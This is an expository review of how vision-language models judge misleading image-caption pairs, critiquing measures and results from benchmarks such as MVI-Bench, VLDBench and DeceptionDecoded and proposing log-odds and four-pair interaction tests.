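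A model's separate accuracies before and after a swap don't determine how often it judges both members of a pair correctly. If it is right 80% of the time before the swap and 60% after, it could be right on both members in anywhere from 40% to 60% of pairs. Published results often give only the separate accuracies, and a measure built from them has the same limitation.

One such measure comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MVI-Bench*. Their test has 624 pairs of images, each pair sharing one multiple-choice question. One image is normal and the other contains something that fools the eye, such as stools that look like mushrooms, a mirror reflection or an optical illusion. "Misleading" here means visually deceptive, and the images carry no false claim about an event. The researchers define a model's sensitivity as the difference between its accuracy on the normal images and on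 the deceptive ones, divided by its accuracy on the normal images:

MVI-Sensitivity = |accuracy on normal − accuracy on misleading| / accuracy on normal

GPT-5-Chat's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on the optical illusions, so its sensitivity was 29 / 90, or about 32%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell from 86.54% to 54.81% on the mirror reflections, a sensitivity of about 37%. Across all six categories of deception, Claude-3.7-Sonnet's sensitivity was 42.10%, and the small open model Molmo-7B had the highest sensitivity of the 18 models tested, at 48.69%.

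The sensitivity formula doesn't support Chen and colleagues' interpretation of Molmo's figure, that the deceptive cues affected nearly half of its responses. A model that got 80 of 100 pairs right with the normal images and 80 right with the deceptive ones would have a sensitivity of zero. But if it failed on different pairs each time, up to 40 pairs could have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a model whose accuracy rose on the deceptive images would get the same score as one whose accuracy fell by the same amount.

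The way Chen and colleagues chose the images probably makes the drops larger too. They first ran two small VLMs on the questions and discarded some that both models answered correctly for both images, which cut the collection from 1,578 questions to 1,248. They also shuffled the answer options at every query to prevent a bias toward particular letters. This is sensible for measuring accuracy over the whole set, but it means that the order of the options changed along with the image between the two members of a pair.

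### Change in probability and in log-odds

To measure how far confidence moved, the tester should first convert every confidence figure to one scale, such as the probability that the pair is misleading. A verdict of "misleading" at 70% becomes 0.70. A verdict of "not misleading" at 85% becomes 0.15, provided the model's confidence in the two answers adds up to 100%. The tester can then subtract one probability from the other to find the change.

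Equal changes in probability can mean quite different things. A detector that goes from 0.50 to 0.59 has become slightly less undecided. One that goes from 0.90 to 0.99 has cut its estimated chance of being wrong about the pair from one in ten to one in a hundred. Log-odds show the difference. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
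| 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

The first detector's log-odds moved by 0.36 and the second's by 2.40. Log-odds also suit the problem because the effects of independent pieces of evidence can be added together. If a street sign is three times as likely to appear in a misleading pair as in an accurate one, seeing it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds, whatever they were before.

The log-odds scale has no limits, so a stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds. Dang and colleagues avoid this by clipping probabilities to just above 0 and just below 1, but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen. Clipping at 0.99 turns 100% into 4.60, and clipping at 0.999 turns it into 6.91. One of Fauzan and Surya's models had an average stated confidence of 100% in the thickest fog, and the clipping rule would almost entirely determine the log-odds for such a model. A tester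 should therefore report the limit and, for stated confidence, also give the change in plain probability.

### The VLDBench housing swaps

Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025) built *VLDBench*, a collection of 31,339 news articles, each with its lead image, to test whether models can detect disinformation. In an experiment close to the swaps described here, they replaced misleading elements with accurate ones and reported the results in an appendix.

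The model Llama 3.2 first judged the claim "Housing costs are stable across Europe", which went on to say that most people could easily afford to buy or rent. It called this misinformation, with 70% confidence. It then judged a replacement claim that property prices had risen by 47% between 2010 and 2022 and rents by 18%, and called this real, with 85% confidence.

The swap had a much larger effect than the 15% increase in confidence that Raza and colleagues report, because that increase compares confidence in opposite verdicts. The model was 70% confident that the original claim was misinformation and 85% confident that the new claim was not. If its confidence in the two verdicts adds up to 100%, the probability of misinformation fell from 0.70 to 0.15, a drop of 55 percentage points. In log-odds, it fell by 2.58, from 0.85 to −1.73.

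The confidence figures a model gives for each option don't always add up to 100%. Dang and colleagues asked for a separate figure for each option and allowed totals above or below 100%. The new claim also differs from the old one in style, because it contains precise dates and percentages. Without a control swap, nobody can tell how much of the change in verdict or confidence came from the facts and how much from the more authoritative wording.

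The second experiment used two pictures, one of a dense city and one of a suburb. The city's caption said that such areas are often perceived as expensive and congested and asked whether this is always the case. The suburb's caption said that suburbs are frequently idealized as spacious and affordable. Raza and colleagues showed the model each picture with its own caption and then exchanged the captions, and these are the confidence figures they report:

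| | City caption | Suburb caption |
|---|---|---|
| City picture | 92% | 80% |
| Suburb picture | 72% | 65% |

The reported result of the exchange is a 12-point fall for the city picture, from 92% to 80%, and a 7-point rise for the suburb picture, from 65% to 72%. But the model was asked whether it agreed that the place was expensive, not whether the pair was misleading. The two changes can't be compared until it is clear which answer each percentage refers to.

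For the city picture, the model leaned toward "expensive" with both captions. For the suburb picture with its own caption, the latest version of the paper reports "affordable" at 65%, which converts to a 0.35 probability of "expensive". The result for the suburb picture with the other caption is ambiguous. The latest version labels it "expensive" at 72%, but an earlier version printed the model's reply, which contains no yes or no. The reply describes a quiet residential neighborhood and a picture that challenges the perception of dense areas as expensive. A reader could easily take that as a "no" at 72%, or a 0.28 probability of "expensive".

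The ambiguity changes the measured effect of swapping captions. On the city picture, replacing the suburb caption with the city caption raised the log-odds of "expensive" by 1.06. On the suburb picture, the same replacement raised them by 1.56 if the latest version's label is right, but lowered them by 0.33 if the model meant "no". The city caption therefore either made both places seem more expensive or had opposite effects on the two pictures. If the latest version's label is right, the reported 7-point rise repeats the mistake in the housing claim, because it subtracts confidence in "affordable" from confidence in "expensive".

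One claim and two pictures are too little evidence for Raza and colleagues' suggestion that the model's confidence depends heavily on whether caption and image are aligned. The appendix reports no repeated runs, and it leaves unclear whether the model wrote the percentages or the researchers calculated them from token probabilities. The latest version keeps all the figures and the "+15%".

### What happened across the whole collection

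Raza and colleagues also altered the inputs systematically and measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the flagged articles were truly disinformation with how many of the disinformation articles the model flagged. They made four kinds of change:

| Change | Fall in F1, eight VLMs | Fall in F1, seven text-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Text edits (synonyms, misspellings, added negations) | 1.9–2.8 | 2.7–4.1 |
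| Image edits (blur, noise, resizing) | 2.7–3.4 | 1.8–3.2 |
| Mismatch (image from another article, or contradictory caption) | 5.4–7.0 | 5.5–6.8 |
| Text and image edits together | 9.8–12.6 | 9.4–11.8 |

The VLMs' scores fell far more with mismatched pairs than with text edits. Raza and colleagues see this as a weakness, but that depends on whether the original labels are still correct after the change. Suppose an accurate article about a flood is paired with a photograph of an unrelated flood. The new pair may well be misleading, but a model that detects the mismatch and classifies the pair as misleading is marked wrong if the original label still counts. Raza and colleagues score each changed set against the unchanged one and do not describe relabeling the mismatched pairs.

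The effect could be large. In VLDBench, 57.1% of articles are labeled "Likely" disinformation. If mismatches made every innocent article misleading, a perfect detector would correctly flag all the articles. Against the old labels, only 57.1% of its flags would count as right, and its F1 would fall from 100 to about 73. Real mismatches won't all be misleading, but the example shows that F1 can fall even when a detector's verdicts are correct.

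Some of the text edits can also change the right answer, since adding "not" to a true sentence usually makes it false. Negation lowered accuracy by an average of 9.44%, compared with 5.79% for misspellings and 3.99% for synonyms, so the largest drop came from the edit most likely to change the right answer.

The text-only column is harder to explain. These models received the article text and no image, so blurring an image should not have affected them. Their F1 scores on the unedited articles varied by only about half a point between runs, too little to explain falls of 1.8 to 3.2 points. The models might have received altered versions of VLDBench's written image descriptions, although the listed input for text-only models is the article text alone. One row is evidently a copying error. It gives the text-only model InternLM2-7B the same figures as the VLM InternVL2-8B, including a starting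 F1 of 66.68, but the main results give InternLM2-7B an F1 of 50.50. Without that row, six text-only models still have unexplained drops.

The text-only models might have received the contradictory captions as text, which would explain some of their drop under mismatch. But they dropped about as much as the VLMs did, so the VLMs' drop is poor evidence that the VLMs were comparing image with text.

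The labels measure something other than whether a pair misleads. GPT-4o assigned them, and human experts reviewed them. The prompt lists 12 rhetorical techniques, including emotional appeal, repetition and "specific word choices", and tells the model to answer "Likely" if it finds any of them. The latest version of the paper also gives a stricter definition, which requires a verifiably false claim or a manipulated element used to persuade the reader. More than half of the items, which came from outlets such as Reuters, AP and the Financial Times, were labeled likely disinformation, which suggests the looser rule had more influence. Two experts who labeled 200 items without seeing any model output agreed with the final labels 92% of the time, but they followed the same guidelines. An accurate pair that uses emotional language could therefore count as disinformation, and correcting a false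 caption might not change the label.

### Why detecting a mismatch needs an interaction

A detector could pass both a caption swap and an image swap without ever comparing the caption with the image. Consider these four pairs, which combine two photographs with two captions:

| | Caption a: first city, year of the old flood | Caption b: second city, this morning |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A: the old flood in the first city | Accurate | Misleading |
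| Photograph B: the second city this morning | Misleading | Accurate |

Suppose a judge is additive, meaning that its log-odds of "misleading", L, are the sum of an image term f and a caption term g. Then L(A, b) = f(A) + g(b) for image A and caption b, and likewise for the other pairs. The image term might depend on whether the photograph looks faded, and the caption term on whether the text contains "this morning". The judge answers "misleading" whenever L is above a threshold t.

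For the two accurate pairs, the log-odds add up to

L(A, a) + L(B, b) = f(A) + g(a) + f(B) + g(b)

For the two misleading pairs, they add up to

L(A, b) + L(B, a) = f(A) + g(b) + f(B) + g(a)

Both totals contain the same four terms, so they are always equal. To get both accurate pairs right, the judge must score each at or below t, so their total is at most 2t. To get both misleading pairs right, it must score each above t, so their total is more than 2t. Equal totals can't meet both conditions, so an additive judge gets at least one of the four pairs wrong, whatever its terms and threshold. The same argument applies to any score that always rises with the sum, so converting log-odds to probabilities doesn't change this result.

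It can still get the other three right. With f(A) = 1, f(B) = −2, g(a) = −2, g(b) = 1 and a threshold of zero, the original flood pair, A with b, scores 2, so the judge labels it misleading. After the caption swap, A with a scores −1, and after the image swap, B with b also scores −1. Both swaps correctly change the verdict and shift the score by a large amount. The judge's error appears only on the fourth pair, this morning's photograph with the old caption, which scores −4 and is confidently labeled accurate.

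Getting all four right requires an interaction, a part of the score that depends on how the image and caption go together. A tester can measure it as

interaction = L(A, b) + L(B, a) − L(A, a) − L(B, b)

This is zero for an additive judge, and positive when the crossed pairs look more misleading than the two separate terms would predict. The calculation should use log-odds, because probabilities can show an apparent interaction where there is none. If one photograph and one caption each add 2 to log-odds that start at zero, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with either one and to 0.98 with both. The caption raises the probability less with that photograph only because the probability is already close to 1.

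A detector can have a positive interaction and still fail to separate misleading pairs from accurate ones. Suppose it gives the two accurate pairs probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60 of being misleading, and the two crossed pairs 0.90 and 0.50. The interaction is 3.18, so the match between image and caption clearly affects the detector's scores. But the accurate pair at 0.60 scores higher than the misleading pair at 0.50, so no threshold can classify all four correctly.

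VLDBench's city and suburb pictures form the same kind of table, although the question was about expense. Applying the same formula to the log-odds of "expensive" gives 0.51 with the published label for the ambiguous cell, but −1.38 if the vague reply in that cell is read as "no", so the sign depends on how one reply is interpreted.

To find out whether a detector compares image with caption, a tester should therefore run all four pairs and give credit only when all four verdicts are right. Random guessing then scores about 6%, and every additive judge scores zero.

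## Whether models notice a changed caption more than a changed image

A detector that compares an image with its caption may still respond more readily to a change in one than in the other. Much of the evidence on this comes from DeceptionDecoded, a collection of 12,000 image-caption pairs. Wu and colleagues built it from real news items by changing either the caption or the image and keeping the other fixed.

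### The DeceptionDecoded pairs

Wu and colleagues started with 2,000 captioned photographs from the news archive VisualNews, divided equally among ten topics. They kept only captions that described events of public interest in clear, neutral language and named nobody. They then had GPT-4o play the role of publishers who might release altered versions. For each publisher, it picked up to three areas of society to influence, such as public health or political polarization, and wrote a plan for doing so.

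Each news item has six variants. Three pair the original photograph with a caption that GPT-4o rewrote. The other three pair the original caption with a new picture that the image generator FLUX made from GPT-4o's description. Each set of three has one harmless, one subtly misleading and one significantly misleading change.

One photograph shows people laying flowers near the place in Ukraine where Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 crashed. The harmless caption rephrases this description. The subtle one describes the locals as "seemingly indifferent to the crash site", and the significant one says they are celebrating near the remains of the aircraft. In one example of a changed image, the original shows the letters of Mexico City's new acronym in a city square, and the significant variant turns the scene into a chaotic protest.

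Along with the image and caption, each model received a trustworthy article about the event. Under the main prompt, the model had to judge whether the creator had intentionally distorted the news piece to mislead readers, making the image, caption and article inconsistent. The prompt also specified that using AI to make an image does not by itself count as distortion. Without that instruction, a model could have objected to every changed image, since all of them are AI-generated.

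### Detection rates and false alarms

The table shows the percentage of misleading changes each model caught with the main prompt, and the percentage of harmless changes it wrongly called misleading.

| Model | Subtle, caption | Subtle, image | Significant, caption | Significant, image | False alarms, caption | False alarms, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5 | 56.9 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
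| o4-mini | 72.4 | 46.3 | 94.0 | 66.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 53.3 | 93.0 | 73.9 | 7.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 51.7 | 93.3 | 69.3 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 | 50.3 | 90.2 | 71.1 | 9.7 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.8 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 63.5 | 9.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6 | 28.8 | 82.5 | 42.2 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.5 | 21.8 | 58.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
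| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8 | 21.3 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 9.1 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two more models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, called nothing misleading. In each of the top six rows, the detection rate was 17 to 29 percentage points higher for changed captions than for changed images. The advantage for captions is less consistent in the lower rows. GPT-4o-mini and Llama caught slightly more of the subtle image changes than the subtle caption changes, but missed most of both.

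Ten of the twelve models in the table raised more false alarms over harmless images than over harmless captions, and the other two raised equally many. Inattention to images can't explain this, because models that paid little attention to them should have left the harmless ones alone. The better models evidently responded to the new pictures, but they were worse at telling misleading pictures from harmless ones than at making the same distinction with captions. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable, since a generated picture can mislead readers whatever the prompt says about AI tools.

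The misleading and harmless versions of a news item form a swapped pair, and a model's accuracy on each version limits how often it could have judged both correctly. With significant caption changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 93.0% of the misleading versions and 92.2% of the harmless ones, so it got both right for between 85.2% and 92.2% of the news items. For significant image changes, the range is 54.2% to 73.9%. The ranges for subtle changes don't overlap either, at 64.2% to 72.0% for captions and 33.6% to 53.3% for images. Gemini's advantage on captions therefore can't come merely from a greater tendency to call them misleading.

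The size of the advantage depends on the prompt. A second prompt asked whether the piece conveyed "a biased, controversial, or manipulated message", without mentioning inconsistencies. With this prompt, o4-mini caught 91.2% of the significant caption changes, close to its 94.0% with the main prompt, but only 41.8% of the significant image changes, compared with 66.5%. Asking about inconsistencies also raised its false alarms on harmless images from 8.4% to 21.3%, so it caught more image changes partly because it flagged more images overall.

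Wu and colleagues ran each model once, always taking the most probable token, and didn't ask how confident it was. Their results therefore show which verdicts were right but not how far confidence moved. The final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers the same 14 models as the 2025 version. The newest model dates from April 2025, so current models may do considerably better on images.

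### Blaming the right element

A model that answered "yes" also had to name the caption or the image as the source of the distortion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro detected a changed caption, it almost always named the caption. When it detected a significantly changed image, it named the image only about 70% of the time, compared with about 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most of the remaining cases, the models named the caption, even though it was the accurate original.

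If a catch counts only when the model names the element that changed, Gemini's score on significant image changes falls from 73.9% to 51.9%, and its advantage on captions over images grows from 19 points to 41. GPT-4o is an exception. Its caption advantage shrinks from 24 points to 19, because it named the right element for 96% of the significantly changed images it caught and 91% of the significantly changed captions it caught.

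When a picture clashes with its caption, either could be wrong, and in DeceptionDecoded the article shows which one is. Gemini and Claude may have detected the clash and then blamed the caption by default, without checking the article. They may instead have wrongly identified a fault in the caption and missed the clash with the picture. The published rates can't distinguish these possibilities.

The models were also weaker on image changes when asked to identify which areas of society the publisher wanted to influence. GPT-4o's F1 was 75.9 for significant caption changes and 55.4 for significant image changes. GPT-4o-mini never scored above 3.2 on this task, even though it detected 45.9% of the significant caption changes. The answer key was the areas GPT-4o had chosen when it planned each variant, so a different but sensible answer counted as wrong.

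### Other explanations for the caption advantage

The image labels are less reliable than the caption labels. Three graduate students compared 240 variants with their originals and judged whether each change could mislead an average reader. Their majority verdict contradicted 13 of the 120 image labels and one of the 120 caption labels. The students also disagreed with one another more often about image changes (26) than caption changes (10).

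Of these 36 cases of disagreement, 32 involved subtly misleading variants. In one of them, the original photograph shows a car driving through floodwater in Mill Valley, California, and the new picture adds smoke and people carrying their belongings. The displaced people could be read as exaggerating the disaster or as just a realistic detail of a flood.

If the sample contained 40 subtle image changes and all 13 contradicted labels were among them, a model that always agreed with the students would catch only 27 of the 40, or about 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53.3% would then be much weaker evidence that it failed to see the image. This assumes the worst case, because Wu and colleagues don't say which classes the 13 labels belonged to. For significant changes, where people rarely disagreed, doubtful labels probably explain little of the gap.

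The image generator made a larger measurable difference. Wu and colleagues took 200 misleading cases and replaced the FLUX images with ones from GPT-image-1, a newer generator. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 51.0% to 66.0% for subtle changes and from 69.0% to 84.0% for significant ones. On the full collection, it had caught 70.2% of subtle caption changes and 93.3% of significant ones, so the newer images would close most of the gap between image and caption changes if the 200 cases are typical.

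| Model | Subtle captions, full set | Subtle images, FLUX | Subtle images, GPT-image-1 | Subtle images, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.8 | 42.5 | 64.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6 | 22.5 | 53.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.5 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

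With GPT-image-1, the better generator, four of the six models caught subtle image changes more often than they had caught subtle caption changes. For significant changes, four of the six still caught captions more often, including GPT-4o and both larger open models. The new images may be easier to catch partly because they are more blatant. In one case about a fire at a powerhouse, the publisher planned to add a crowd and fireworks, and GPT-4o-mini missed them in the FLUX image but not in GPT-image-1's more vivid version. The test also left out harmless images, so it can't show whether the models became better at judging images or just flagged more of them.

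The last column comes from another 200 cases, in which Google's Nano Banana model edited the original photograph instead of generating a new picture. Detection fell again. For significant changes, GPT-4o caught 61.0% of the edited images, compared with 84.0% of the fully generated ones. An edited photograph keeps more of the real scene, which may make the misleading detail harder to notice. A model's detection rate for image changes therefore depends partly on the tool used to make them.

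There is no common scale for how subtle a caption change is compared with an image change. The caption "locals celebrate near the remains of a downed aircraft" states its falsehood outright, while a picture has to suggest one. DeceptionDecoded can show that models caught these caption changes more often than these image changes, but not that they would do so if the two were equally strong.

Finally, the trustworthy article is text, so a model can catch a false caption by comparing it with the article, without using the photograph. To catch a false image, it must first work out what the picture shows and then compare that with the article. In some cases the caption doesn't help. One original caption says that a sign warns drivers of the road conditions on Donner Pass Road in California, and the article is about a snow survey. In the changed picture, the sign warns of extreme heat. The caption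 is still true of the picture, so the mismatch can be found only by comparing the picture with the article. One of the three human checkers missed it.

### Removing the article or the image

Wu and colleagues removed the article in one run, to test how much it mattered, and the image in another. They did this only for misleading captions, all paired with the original, genuine photograph. The figures are again the percentages of these captions caught.

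| Model | Subtle: everything | Subtle: no image | Subtle: no article | Significant: everything | Significant: no image | Significant: no article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 63.4 | 21.8 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6 | 53.6 | 10.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.5 | 35.8 | 6.2 | 58.6 | 67.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8 | 36.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 | 64.4 | 10.2 |

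Models detected changed captions at high rates mostly because they had the article. Without it, GPT-4o caught barely a fifth of the subtle caption changes and about half of the significant ones. Removing the photograph lowered its detection rate by only 5 to 7 points. This is consistent with models catching false captions mainly by comparing them with the article. The same tests on changed images would be needed to show how much of the caption advantage disappears without an article.

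Including the photograph raised GPT-4o's detection of subtle changes from 63.4% to 70.2% but lowered detection for the other three models. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell by almost half, from 36.8% to 18.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the declines to captions that fit the photograph but contradict the article, because the match makes a weaker model more likely to accept the caption. For example, a photograph of people standing near a crash site could easily fit a caption that calls them indifferent.

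That explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only misleading captions. If adding an image makes GPT-4o-mini less likely to flag any caption, even a harmless one, then the image isn't necessarily hiding a contradiction. Testing harmless captions with and without the image would help check this, as would pairing the misleading captions with unrelated photographs.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, reports a result closer to GPT-4o's. The detector it describes did worse overall when it had the headline without the image. It still recognized most harmless previews but missed more of the misleading ones. Adding a genuine image can therefore help one detector and harm another, so testers need to try both conditions on the model they plan to use.

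### Polished captions and prompts that presume an answer

The misleading captions in DeceptionDecoded have the tone of professional news reports. When Wu and colleagues had the captions rewritten in a sensational style, the models identified more of them as misleading. For example, "Terrorist attack causes massive fire on M6", a caption about a lorry fire on a British motorway, became "Catastrophic terrorist attack ignites inferno on M6". Both versions are false, so the models should give them the same verdict.

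The rewriting instructions were to preserve the facts, which would make this a control swap, but some rewrites added to the claim. One caption said that an explosion at a military facility "raises questions about government transparency", and its rewrite said that the explosion "sparks outrage and demands for government accountability!" A model might reasonably find the second caption more misleading, because it reports a public reaction missing from the first. The experiment also needed accurate captions in a sensational style. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the models use tone as a shortcut or respond to the stronger claims.

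Hints in the prompt had a much larger effect. One version added that the news piece was likely to contain intentional distortions, and another that it came from reputable outlets and was therefore unlikely to contain any. The table shows the percentage of items each model called misleading, with caption and image changes combined.

| Model and type of item | No hint | "Likely distorted" | "Reputable source" |
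|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, misleading items | 71.1 | 87.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o, harmless items | 17.7 | 38.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, misleading items | 73.0 | 84.6 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmless items | 13.7 | 27.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, misleading items | 35.3 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless items | 4.1 | 96.6 | 0.4 |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 41.8 points when the prompt included a hint that presumed honesty. Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always followed the hint, labeling almost everything misleading with one hint and almost nothing misleading with the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts changed least among the stronger models, but the reassuring hint still cut its detection rate from 66.1% to 47.5%.

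The hints seem to have changed GPT-4o's threshold for answering "misleading" more than its ability to tell misleading items from harmless ones. With no hint, the log-odds of its flag rate were 2.4 higher for misleading items than for harmless ones. The difference was still 2.4 with the suspicious hint and rose to 2.7 with the reassuring one. A judge who learns that a source is reputable should become somewhat less suspicious, but these models also had an article that exposed the misleading changes, and the hint often outweighed it.

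These shifts are larger than most of the differences between captions and images. Even a slight presumption in the prompt could outweigh the effect of a swap if the wording differs between the two runs.

Wu and colleagues also used 6,000 of their pairs to train the two models that had called nothing misleading. They then tested both on other misinformation collections with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real items. On FakeNewsNet, LLaVA rose from 43.73 to 65.22 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.87 to 68.59. On Fakeddit, a set of Reddit posts, LLaVA rose only from 34.63 to 39.43 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 32.69 to 41.96. Half of the Fakeddit items were fake, so always giving the same answer would score 33.3, and both models started close to that. Some of the gain may come from the models no longer answering "no" almost every time. The published results don't separate captions from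 images, so they don't show whether training would reduce the caption advantage.

### Charts, where the image is easier to fault

*When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of misleading charts, found the opposite pattern. It sorted 3,015 chart-caption pairs by where the fault lay. Only the chart was faulty in 1,110 pairs, only the caption in 793, both in 501, and neither in 611.

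The chart faults are in the design, such as an axis that exaggerates differences because it doesn't start at zero, or two vertical axes with unrelated scales. The captions instead contain faulty reasoning, as in one that uses more than 13,000 vaccinations in South Africa on a single day to claim that "herd immunity is right around the corner". The number may be correct, but one good day doesn't support that conclusion.

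Each model received descriptions of seven chart faults and seven caption faults, and had to name the ones present or answer "None". Lalai and colleagues scored the answers with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each type of fault and gives common types more weight. Here it runs from 0 to 1. All eight VLMs scored higher when the only fault was in the chart:

| Model | Only the caption is faulty | Only the chart is faulty |
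|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The advantage for chart faults was smaller over the whole collection, including the clean pairs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.63 on chart faults and 0.52 on caption faults, while Qwen3-VL scored 0.47 and 0.46.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the reversal. The tasks also differ in where the evidence is. DeceptionDecoded's false captions contradict an article that the model can read, whereas the chart captions often draw a bad conclusion from correct data, and the model has no article to check them against. Many chart faults also have a recognizable appearance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.89 on double axes but only 0.12 on uneven bins, which group the data into intervals of different sizes.

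Scores on the caption faults vary just as much. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 on unsupported claims of cause and effect, which often have telltale wording. It scored 0.04 on captions that misread the chart, the fault that most directly requires comparing the caption with the chart. The score is low partly because these captions are rare, making up 1.43% of all caption errors. GPT-5 found 62% of them but also scored 0.04, because about 98% of the captions it flagged for this fault did not have it.

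The clean charts in the four groups of pairs came from r/DataIsBeautiful, a Reddit forum for attractive charts, and many of the faulty ones came from r/DataIsUgly. The groups therefore differ in source and style as well as in where the fault lies. They resemble the four cells of an interaction test, but Lalai and colleagues did not make them by swapping captions or charts. The scores show which faults models could name, but not how their answers would change if someone corrected a chart and left its caption alone.

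The models also often reported faults in clean pairs. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least one fault in 53% of them, GPT-5 in 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 91%. This would be a serious problem on social media, where most charts are probably harmless. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly reported a chart fault in 45% of the clean pairs and a caption fault in only 17%. Although the two studies differ on which misleading element is easier to catch, several strong models in both were more likely to report a fault in a harmless image than in a harmless caption.

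The prompts may have encouraged this, because they introduced the faults as ways people spread misinformation. Lalai and colleagues tried slightly more neutral wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its overall F1 barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.61. But the new prompt kept the sentence about spreading misinformation, so they didn't test whether that framing matters.

A model might also recognize a truncated axis when given a checklist of faults, yet still read an exaggerated difference off the same chart. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested how well models answered questions about charts that distort their data. On average, accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing.

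### Adding an image to a news item

An image can affect a model's decision even when the model's task isn't to detect deception. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked four VLMs to rate the likelihood of resharing 500 news items from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false. The models saw each item both as text only and with an image, under 25 conditions that included various simulated user profiles, with ten runs per condition.

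Adding the image raised the resharing rate by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. These are relative increases, so a rate of 40% for false news would rise to about 46%. Across all items, the average increase estimated with a statistical model was 6.9 percentage points.

The effect varied by model. For false news, the rate rose by 20.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 21.2% for Qwen2-VL. Images had less effect on Claude 3 Haiku, the only one of the four models whose increase was not significantly larger for false news than for true news.

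Plebe and colleagues also tested a blank image to control for the mere presence of a picture. It made no significant difference to resharing, so the increase seems to come from what the pictures show. The content of the photographs may also explain the result in DeceptionDecoded, where adding a genuine photograph halved GPT-4o-mini's detection of subtle caption changes. In both experiments, the image made GPT-4o-mini more accepting of false text, although resharing and detection are different tasks.

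A higher resharing rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model judged the news to be true. The model may just be predicting that people share posts with pictures more often, as they do. Plebe and colleagues also caution that they have no human baseline for how often each simulated user should share, so comparing the rates with and without images is more informative than the rates themselves. All four models are old, three were small even for their time, and the news was almost entirely about American politics.

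The images also complicate the results, because Plebe and colleagues collected the main picture from each PolitiFact article, and some of these may be the fact-checkers' own illustrations instead of pictures that spread with the claim. The study also tested adding a picture to a text, which is different from replacing an accurate picture with a misleading one. The researchers leave pairing the same news text with different images to future work.

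## How models weigh a caption against an image that contradicts it

Suppose the flood photograph shows water at the door handles, but its caption puts the water at the upstairs windows. A model asked how high the water rose may answer from the photograph, from the caption, or with a height that matches neither. This matters for detecting misleading captions because a model that relies on the caption to describe the scene has nothing independent to check the caption against.

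### Blind faith in text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. They paired each question in turn with a text that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and one that was irrelevant. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

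The researchers also asked each question with only the image and with only the text. They kept the cases where these two answers differed and checked which one the model repeated when it had both sources:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

These are the ratios, as percentages, for six of the models when the text was wrong:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web-page brands |
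|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
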